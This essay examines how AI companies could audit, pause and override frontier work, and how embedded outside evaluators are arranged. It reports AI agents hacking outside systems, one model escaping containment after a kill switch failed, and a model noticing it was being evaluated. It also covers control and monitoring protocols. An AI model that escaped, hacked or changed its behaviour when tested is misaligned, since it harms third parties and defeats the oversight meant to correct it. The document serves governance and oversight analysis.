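Bodkin and colleagues expect a pair of full-time auditors to complete about two audits a week. At that pace, 90 audits would take 45 weeks, nearly three times the typical 110-day gap between major models. Random audits could therefore reveal within a few months that staff had widely stopped understanding their work, but would take longer to reveal that only a few teams had. Auditors would have to follow warning signs to catch those teams sooner, and the formula does not apply to audits chosen that way.

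The formula also assumes that failures are independent, so that knowing whether one contribution failed doesn't help predict whether another did. This may well be wrong, because people on the same team share habits and deadlines. In an extreme case, each team would understand either all of its work or none of it. Seventeen audits spread over four teams would then provide only as much information as four independent ones, and the chance of detecting a 25% failure rate would drop from 99% to 68%. The drop would be smaller if auditors spread their audits across many teams.

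The failure rate in the table is the rate at which teams would fail the audit, which may be lower than the rate at which they lack understanding. If a quarter of contributions were poorly understood but teams talked their way through half of the audits of those contributions, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

### Signs that people are checking less

Bodkin and colleagues cite code review as evidence that attention is falling. In code review, one programmer reads and comments on another's changes before the project accepts them. They studied 2,135 public code collections from 224 organisations that develop AI, and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, from about 4.0 in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026 for changes with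 no detectable use of AI, and to 1.4 for changes with detectable use.

Much of that decline comes from changes getting longer. For changes without detectable AI use, the monthly figures work out at about 1.5 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in the second quarter of 2026, a drop of around a fifth. Another person reviewed close to 80% of these changes throughout. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of contributors.

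Forty-two accounts submit changes in very large numbers, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout the study, the share fell less, typically to 40%.

These figures are a rough proxy for how closely people read code, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it, and public projects may differ from the private work of frontier companies. They also don't show whether comprehension audits would work, because no company has tried them. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. It would test whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time.

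Because the pilot would not restrict any work, it would show whether auditors can grade understanding consistently but not whether a company would obey a pause. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that if nearly every team passed, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too weak to detect a lack of understanding.

### False alarms and appeals

Auditors who can stop dangerous work will sometimes stop safe work by mistake, and more audits make this more likely even as they catch more real failures. Suppose that auditors wrongly failed only 2% of well-understood contributions. By the sampling formula, at a company where every contribution was well understood, 17 audits would still produce at least one mistaken pause 29% of the time, and 90 audits would do so 84% of the time.

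A dispute in June 2026 gives an idea of how much a pause can disrupt. The US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Full access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the method. The order was certainly much broader than the problem it addressed, though whether it was a false alarm is still open to argument.

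Perez recommends that any emergency order to stop an AI system name the activity it covers, give reasons, state what must happen before work resumes, and expire unless renewed. The same rules would suit an auditor's pause because they would make a mistaken pause shorter and easier to challenge.

Appeals are harder to design. If an appeal lifted the pause, a company could appeal every finding and keep working until it released the model. If the pause stays in force, as Bodkin and colleagues propose, a false alarm stops work for as long as the appeal takes, and they set no deadline for the review board's ruling. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this better by setting deadlines. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would get an answer within five days. The order would stay in force during that time, and the company could then go to court. A deadline of about five days would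 make sense for comprehension audits too.

### The cost of pausing alone

A company that gives an auditor the right to pause work may fall behind competitors that don't, without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that the supervisor's power to stop training and releases should take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up. Until then, companies would publish their own limits, and anyone could see when a company crossed one. This removes most of the disadvantage of going first, but it also removes most of the protection until enough companies join, which could take years.

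The objection is much stronger against some pauses than others. A company that stopped its main training run for a month could lose its lead, but holding back one poorly understood dataset until its team can explain it might delay work by a few days. A comprehension audit is more disruptive when more releases depend on the contribution, so if software that every team uses failed its audit, nearly everything could stop. Auditors would face the most pressure to pass that kind of work.

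### Triggers that never apply

A company could publicly agree to let auditors pause work, then write detailed rules that make this power ineffective. It might set the computing power threshold for a pause just above its next planned run, or widen the exceptions until they cover everything important. Rosenbacke and colleagues give both as examples of what could go wrong if a company adopted only part of their scheme.

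Existing promises to pause have a related weakness, because the company usually decides whether it has reached the trigger. For example, a company that signs the EU's code of practice judges for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its top risk category until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached that category. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but Perez notes that development continued. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not confirmed the risk level, and companies can usually say this when a trigger requires certainty.

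Someone outside the audited team should therefore be able to tell whether a trigger applies, and missing evidence should count in favour of a pause. The missing logs in the earlier case would make a good trigger, because it depends only on whether the records exist. A board could also test a proposed list of triggers against the company's decisions over the past year. If the list would not have stopped or delayed any of them, even those people now regret, it is probably too narrow.

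### Pauses as a weapon

Employees could try to win office disputes by using the auditors' power to pause work. A research leader competing for computing power could report a rival team to the auditors, or a safety specialist who had lost an argument over a release could try to reverse the decision through an audit. Even if the auditors acted in good faith, they might end up helping one side.

Random selection gives some protection against misuse because nobody can steer it, and the limit on how much of a team's time audits can take also helps. Bodkin and colleagues bar auditors from judging work they contributed to or supervised, and let the review board assign a second audit team when someone appeals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add fixed terms for supervisors and require them to declare their interests. But neither group offers evidence of how often people misuse pauses. A company that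 adopted a pause right could collect such evidence by confidentially recording who first raised each concern and checking whether the same few people kept prompting pauses that the review board later overturned.

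## Executives who keep the final decision and must explain overrides in writing

An auditor who pauses work may not know everything the pause will delay. In the earlier case, the auditor knows that nine days of logs are missing but may not know that the security team needs the new model to repair a flaw that attackers are already using. The chief executive can learn both facts and can move engineers off another project to restore the logs sooner. This is the best reason to leave the final decision with executives and have the board oversee them.

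A board can dismiss a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model or for losing customers through needless delay. Few people would blame an auditor for the lost customers, so an auditor who made the final decision would have reason to pause work too often.

But executives feel the effects of a delay within weeks, whereas a warning they dismiss may never come true, or may come true after they have left. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them. Requiring executives to explain overrides in writing would leave the decision with them but make them answer the warning first.

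### Who can stop what

Powers at OpenAI vary by decision. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the path from training to release. The table combines the paper's procedures, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, with OpenAI's earlier announcements.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who advises or raises it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model and its safeguards are ready for staff or the public | Safety reviewers and the Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee |
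| Whether to continue a frontier reinforcement learning run (proposed in September) | Staff who prepare the safety documentation | Several senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Whether to stop a job after a top-priority alert | Monitoring software | The safety, security and research teams |
| Whether to stop a job when a model reaches the internet | Monitoring software | Nobody, because the job stops automatically |
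| Whether to publish an incident | Any employee | The Safety Advisory Group, if people disagree |

Many people at OpenAI can therefore stop a job, but the company's August announcement does not say who may resume work that the three teams have paused, or whether an executive can tell the teams to let it run. None of these procedures gives an internal auditor a part in the decision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company follows Californian and European rules. It applies to released models and, in some cases where the risk is that a model evades oversight, to models that staff use internally. That description doesn't include models still in training, although most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 affected them. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's internal practice, but OpenAI began rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI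 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI has also changed who advises its leaders. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the head of safety. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An executive who runs both research and safety is well placed to weigh one against the other. But the chief executive may then hear a single view that already balances the two, and not the case for safety from someone who isn't also responsible for finishing a model. The EU asks companies in its code of practice to keep these jobs separate, so OpenAI would need a different executive to monitor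 the risks from its research.

Other companies have also left the decision with their leaders. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before going ahead with a model, they had to send their decision, along with the reports and internal feedback behind it, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. This comes fairly close to a rule on overrides, because directors would see any objections while they could still intervene. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an internal governance body had to accept the safety case for a model with dangerous capabilities before general release. Meta promised the same year to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk level, and company leaders took part in judging the risk.

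Promises like Meta's are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight among the features that company policies share. But none of the arrangements above, as described, requires an executive who rejects advice to respond in writing. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could not find a frontier company that had described who outside the company could stop any of its work.

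### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in began on 5 July, a day after the internal service its agents were using to pass messages became unstable and stopped. The company halted its frontier models in any research job that could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

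The two-week pause in reinforcement learning came later that summer. On 7 August, after concluding that Astra might be in its top risk category for hacking, OpenAI began to monitor all use of the model with tools. Many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

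These pauses support the case for executive control. Stopping everything was simpler for OpenAI than deciding which jobs to restart, in what order and with how much monitoring. An auditor who knew only about the break-in could not have made those decisions well. Executives also accepted what the company called "great cost and delays" without an auditor or regulator forcing them to. However, they acted after the agents had already broken into another company.

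Accounts differ on when the September pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to halt training within hours of a disclosure on Friday 25 September. 日本時事新聞, drawing on OpenAI's own account, gives 20 September, the day an agent reached an outside chatbot. Both dates may be right if OpenAI stopped some jobs before the rest, but outsiders cannot tell without a dated record of the decision.

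OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could check whether it had met that condition, or who had to be confident. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after engineers investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking. It has also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the models' findings.

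The September incident also tested a rule that OpenAI had announced in August. After a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the job if they cannot. On 20 September the monitoring software detected the agent within 15 minutes. If it raised a top-priority alert then, the job should have stopped within about 45 minutes of the breach, but it ran for about two hours longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed, so at least part of the delay may have been technical. If people were still discussing the alert after 30 minutes, they had in effect overridden the rule without anyone deciding to.

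OpenAI's August announcement does not name anyone who ordered a pause, and the Associated Press reports attribute the September pause to the company. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", because OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Jain explained the decision publicly, but it is not clear who made it.

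Executive control is supposed to work this way, with staff objecting and the company delaying a valuable product. But companies have good reason to publicise the warnings they heeded and keep quiet about the others, so a few well-known pauses reveal little about how often executives listen. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, although it had frozen some of its own reinforcement learning environments in April. A register of overrides would show a board the warnings that executives rejected.

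### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

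1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people in the other three layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

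This is the three lines model with an outside auditor added, but Mascellino doesn't describe the internal team as independent of management. A company could give the job to an internal audit department or to part of its safety team.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the government's AI task force. Stan lists them.

| By | What each company has agreed to do |
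|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The last commitment is the weakest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. A company that misses any of the dates faces no penalty, because the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but described it as only "a start".

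The accord gives nobody a new right to pause work. A determined board committee could hold up a release until the company had fixed a problem, but a board can usually do that anyway. The four layers also include no duty to explain a decision to go ahead despite an auditor's finding. The minimum standards due in January would be an obvious place to add one, and the added burden would be very small.

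### What an override record should contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to leave a record with five parts: who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The first four parts should be written down before anyone acts. The record of an override needs a few additions, because the executive is setting aside a specific warning.

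The executive who can override a pause should rank above the managers whose work has stopped. In the earlier case, the head of research could overrule the auditor, which is a poor arrangement if the head of research also runs the team with the missing logs. The chief executive would be a better choice, with one named deputy for emergencies. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour a "two keys" rule for some irreversible decisions. A company could apply it to publishing a model's weights by requiring the board committee's chair to sign as well.

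**Evidence and dissent.** The executive should read the finding in the auditor's own words, because a summary by the paused team may soften it. Other staff should be able to object before the decision. The formal challenge should come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the work going ahead. The record then shows whether the executive accepted, overrode or ignored each objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only the outside supervisor see the objectors' names. A company without an outside supervisor could give the names to the board committee instead.

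The space for dissent on an override form is useful only if people are willing to object. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who then wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their account of a disputed event, but employees could leave the space blank as easily because they are afraid as because they agree.

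An executive who overrides a pause should explain what the company gains by continuing, why it cannot wait for the problem to be fixed, and what finding would show that the decision was wrong. "We judged the risk acceptable" is not an adequate explanation, because it could be written about any override.

An override should allow specified work to continue within limits while the pause stays in force for everything else. It should also end on a fixed date, because an exception for one weekend can otherwise easily become normal practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, which would stop on an expiry date unless someone renewed their permission.

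Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public map of powers that would name the body that must be told about an override, but they do not say how soon it must be told. If the step is hard to reverse, the head of audit and the chair of the board committee should have the record before work resumes. For other steps, an hour or two afterwards would probably be soon enough. The public would see a summary naming whoever overrode the warning, and the company would have to give a reason and a time limit for withholding anything else.

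After a serious failure, reviewers should judge the decision by what the executive knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues say reviewers should ask whether the executive disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic.

Sweden has used a similar method for new laws since 1909. A council of senior judges examines bills before parliament votes. The judges cannot block a bill, but the government publishes their opinion with it, so the public can see when the government ignores their advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but it does not show that the method would work inside a company. A parliament also has an opposition that can use the judges' opinion, whereas a chief executive's override may go to directors who want to avoid conflict.

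### From pause to override

Suppose the company in the earlier case plans to give its new model to 4,000 staff at 09:00 on Friday, but the auditor pauses the rollout at 14:25 on Wednesday. By 17:30 the engineers have estimated that they can restore the logs by noon on Friday, but that reviewing the nine-day gap will take until Tuesday.

At 08:45 on Thursday, the head of security asks for an exception. Attackers have started exploiting a flaw in software the company runs, and the new model is better than the old one at finding the affected code. The chief executive, here called Ruth Halloran, asks for objections by noon, receives two, and signs this record at 12:40.

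| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work paused | Giving the new model to 4,000 staff, since Wednesday 14:25 |
| Condition for ending the pause | Engineers restore the logs and someone reviews the nine-day gap |
| Evidence | Auditor's report on the logs, engineers' repair estimate, security team's report on the attacks |
| First objection | Head of audit: nobody knows what the model did during the gap, so it should not see sensitive code. Overridden for 40 people, accepted for everyone else |
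| Second objection | A model evaluator: the model could damage the code it is checking. Accepted, so access is read-only |
| Decision and owner | Ruth Halloran, chief executive: 40 security engineers may use the model from 13:30 on Thursday |
| Reasons | Attackers are using the flaw now. In a test on 11 affected files, the old model missed three and the new one missed none. Waiting for the review would leave the flaw open until Tuesday |
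| What would show this was wrong | Any sign that the model left its test environment during the gap |
| Conditions | Only machines with working logs, no internet access, and a person writes and approves every repair |
| Can anyone undo it? | Staff can cut off access within a minute |
| Expiry | Tuesday 12:40, or at once if a permitted machine stops recording |
| Notice | Head of audit and chair of the board committee, Thursday 12:45 |
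| Review | Board committee, within 30 days |
| What happened | Added on Tuesday: see below |

At 02:10 on Saturday, one of the permitted machines stops recording, and the override ends, as its written record requires. The security team loses six hours while engineers repair the machine and Halloran signs a new record. On Tuesday morning the reviewers report that an expired password caused the original gap, and that network records kept elsewhere show no sign that the model left its test environment. The auditor ends the pause at 11:00. At its next meeting, the board committee accepts the decision but criticises Halloran for relying on a test of only 11 files.

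Halloran's decision fell between the two obvious options. The auditor's pause would have left the flaw open for five days, and overriding it after a phone call from the head of research would have given 4,000 people an unexamined model. Having to answer each objection separately made it easier for Halloran to see that the urgent need involved only 40 of them. A good chief executive might have reached the same answer without a form, but the form is more useful when the chief executive is tired or in a hurry.

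### Paperwork, lawsuits and scapegoats

Override records could easily become a formality. An executive might justify every override with the same paragraph, much as NASA managers kept waiving a launch constraint before the Challenger disaster. Staff might also record dissent after the decision, too late to affect it. An auditor can detect some of this by comparing the times on the record with those in the company's systems, and by looking for reasons copied from one override to the next. A company could also require the board committee's signature for a second renewal of an override.

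It is harder to tell from written records whether executives take objections seriously. If a company overrode all 30 of its auditor's pauses in a year, all 30 records could be perfect even though the auditor's power to pause work was worthless. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop work. They also warn that a record provides only an explanation unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty. Directors who read these records must therefore be willing to reverse a decision or, if necessary, replace the person who made it.

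A reasonable decision that turned out badly is easier to defend in court if the reasons were written down at the time. The warning usually exists in writing already, in the auditor's report and in staff messages, so without an override record a court would see the warning and no answer to it. But a signed statement of a known risk would also be useful to anyone who later sued. Company lawyers may object to it for that reason, and executives could resort to bland wording or settle the matter by phone.

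That argument may not persuade an executive who hopes the warning will never come to light, so an override should have no effect without a record. Sweden once had a similar rule, which made a king's decision void unless a minister also signed it. An AI company could build the rule into its software. OpenAI has connected every research job that runs a model to its central off-switch, and a company with such a system could set it to block a paused job from restarting until someone enters the number of a signed record. The head of research could still phone the engineers on Thursday, but they could not resume the job without that number.

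The person who signs the record could also become a scapegoat. A company might have a middle manager sign, then blame that person for a failure that began with the budget or the release date. Limiting overrides to the chief executive and one deputy prevents companies from using middle managers this way. Keeping the evidence and objections with the signature also helps, because reviewers can see who supplied a bad estimate or stayed silent.

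Too much personal risk, however, would make executives overly cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who feared blame for every override would uphold every pause, including mistaken ones, which would leave the final decision to the auditor. Executives should therefore also give written reasons when they uphold a pause that someone has asked them to lift. If Halloran had refused the security team's request and attackers had then exploited the flaw, the board would need to know why she refused.

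## Outside auditors working inside the company

Halloran can override the auditor's pause, and she also runs the company that employs the auditor. Even if she never retaliates, an auditor who owns shares in the company would lose money if a finding delayed an important release. The auditor's promotions and references also depend on people who wanted the model released on Friday. Someone whose salary, savings and prospects depend on another organisation has much less to lose by reporting the same finding.

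Outside auditors may also be able to tell the public what they found, so people need not rely on what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic's risk reports and model documentation run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive has admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The best example so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An internal auditor could have reached the same view, but the public would probably never have heard about it.

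Auditors need to work inside the company because tests from outside are usually short and late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Outside tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors its models everywhere they run.

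Models can often detect when they are being tested. When Apollo asked a model called Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model's reasoning included the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". An auditor inside the company can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work.

### What a frontier AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. Outside auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry standards.

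The audit would cover the whole company, including its hardware, its internal use of AI and the way its leaders make safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes. It matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier AI |
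| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more internal information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Risks across all relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet |

Even at AAL-2, the level recommended for the leading companies, executives who worked hard to hide a problem could therefore deceive an auditor.

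Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for the most agreeable firm. People would also have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry.

Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding. Findings would have no fixed expiry date, but each would lapse once one of its assumptions stopped being true, which could happen within days. Keeping them current would take repeated reviews and automated monitoring, so a single visit of a few weeks could provide only part of an audit.

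Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which now carry out assessments inside AI companies and would benefit from more demand for this work. The assurance levels are still useful, partly because they make it harder to sell a limited audit as a thorough one.

### What Anthropic promised and what it has done

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to let the evaluators see whatever its own risk-assessment teams could see and publish their findings without its editorial control. Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI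 on the same day as Amodei.

In October, Anthropic admitted a six-member METR team and gave it company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has begun talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

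METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

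The redactions fit awkwardly with a promise of no editorial control. Anthropic did not change the main conclusions, and its stated reason for the redactions is plausible. But METR also reported that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation without being able to judge whether they would have agreed with it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough to be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

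Almost anyone qualified to do this work will know people at the companies, because the field is small. METR's ties did not stop it from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about the warning threshold. The objection that the auditors' authority can be revoked is harder to answer, because Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and no regulator enforces it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the four assignments. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two.

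| Assessor | Assignment | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
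| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later test its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site from early December, without payment |

Apollo's audit will test four claims that evidence could disprove: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single clear counterexample would refute the third claim, but Apollo would need to see a large share of the records of internal use to support it.

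**Staff and access.** OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw reasoning. It can also see selected tests, many records of past training and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request and OpenAI's answer, which should make unreasonable refusals embarrassing.

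**Disputes.** Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If that fails, Transluce can raise the matter with the committee directly. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned campaign page, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so some committee members could be hearing a complaint about a company they help to run. However, the committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, so its members could not later blame redactions for a failure to act.

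OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Assessors need rules about more than fees, because an assessor that hopes the company will buy it has a strong reason to please the company. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work in any case.

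**Publication.** *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles for outside assessments that OpenAI published in September. Under these principles, companies would get time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions. The delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but cannot object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

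Transluce accepted a stricter limit and cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found such a model behaving as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, it could not tell the public. The board committee would learn of it and would have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that the monitoring system recorded nothing from some machines for nine days. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot see the relevant records, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused to confirm something and that the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also lets the company keep some true statements out of the report.

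### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the groups could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter employees worried about a manager's reaction.

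OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. The company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

When it announced the pilot, Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's, but it called the pilot a first step and intends to do a broader assessment in early 2027. By 4 December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed its assignment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). According to its head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI was limiting the work to a portion of the training of a single model. If so, Apollo may be unable to reach a conclusion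 on most of its four claims.

The programme falls short of Altman's promise, since an employee who could not read Slack or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do their job. OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which set a lower standard than Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz accepts that it may well meet those commitments. The programme is also a real improvement on three days with a nearly finished model. METR's assignment looks the most promising of the four because METR can decide what to look for and change its approach as it learns more.

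Apollo's complaint is itself useful evidence because it became public during the pilot. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, it might have had to choose between leaving the pilot and publishing a report that seemed more thorough than it was.

### Who pays, selects and dismisses the auditor

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron for years while also selling it consulting services. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron collapsed that December. Enron could influence Bass's career even though it did not employ him, because Andersen depended on the fees Enron paid.

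Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It made the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than the company's managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. It also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a public body to inspect auditors.

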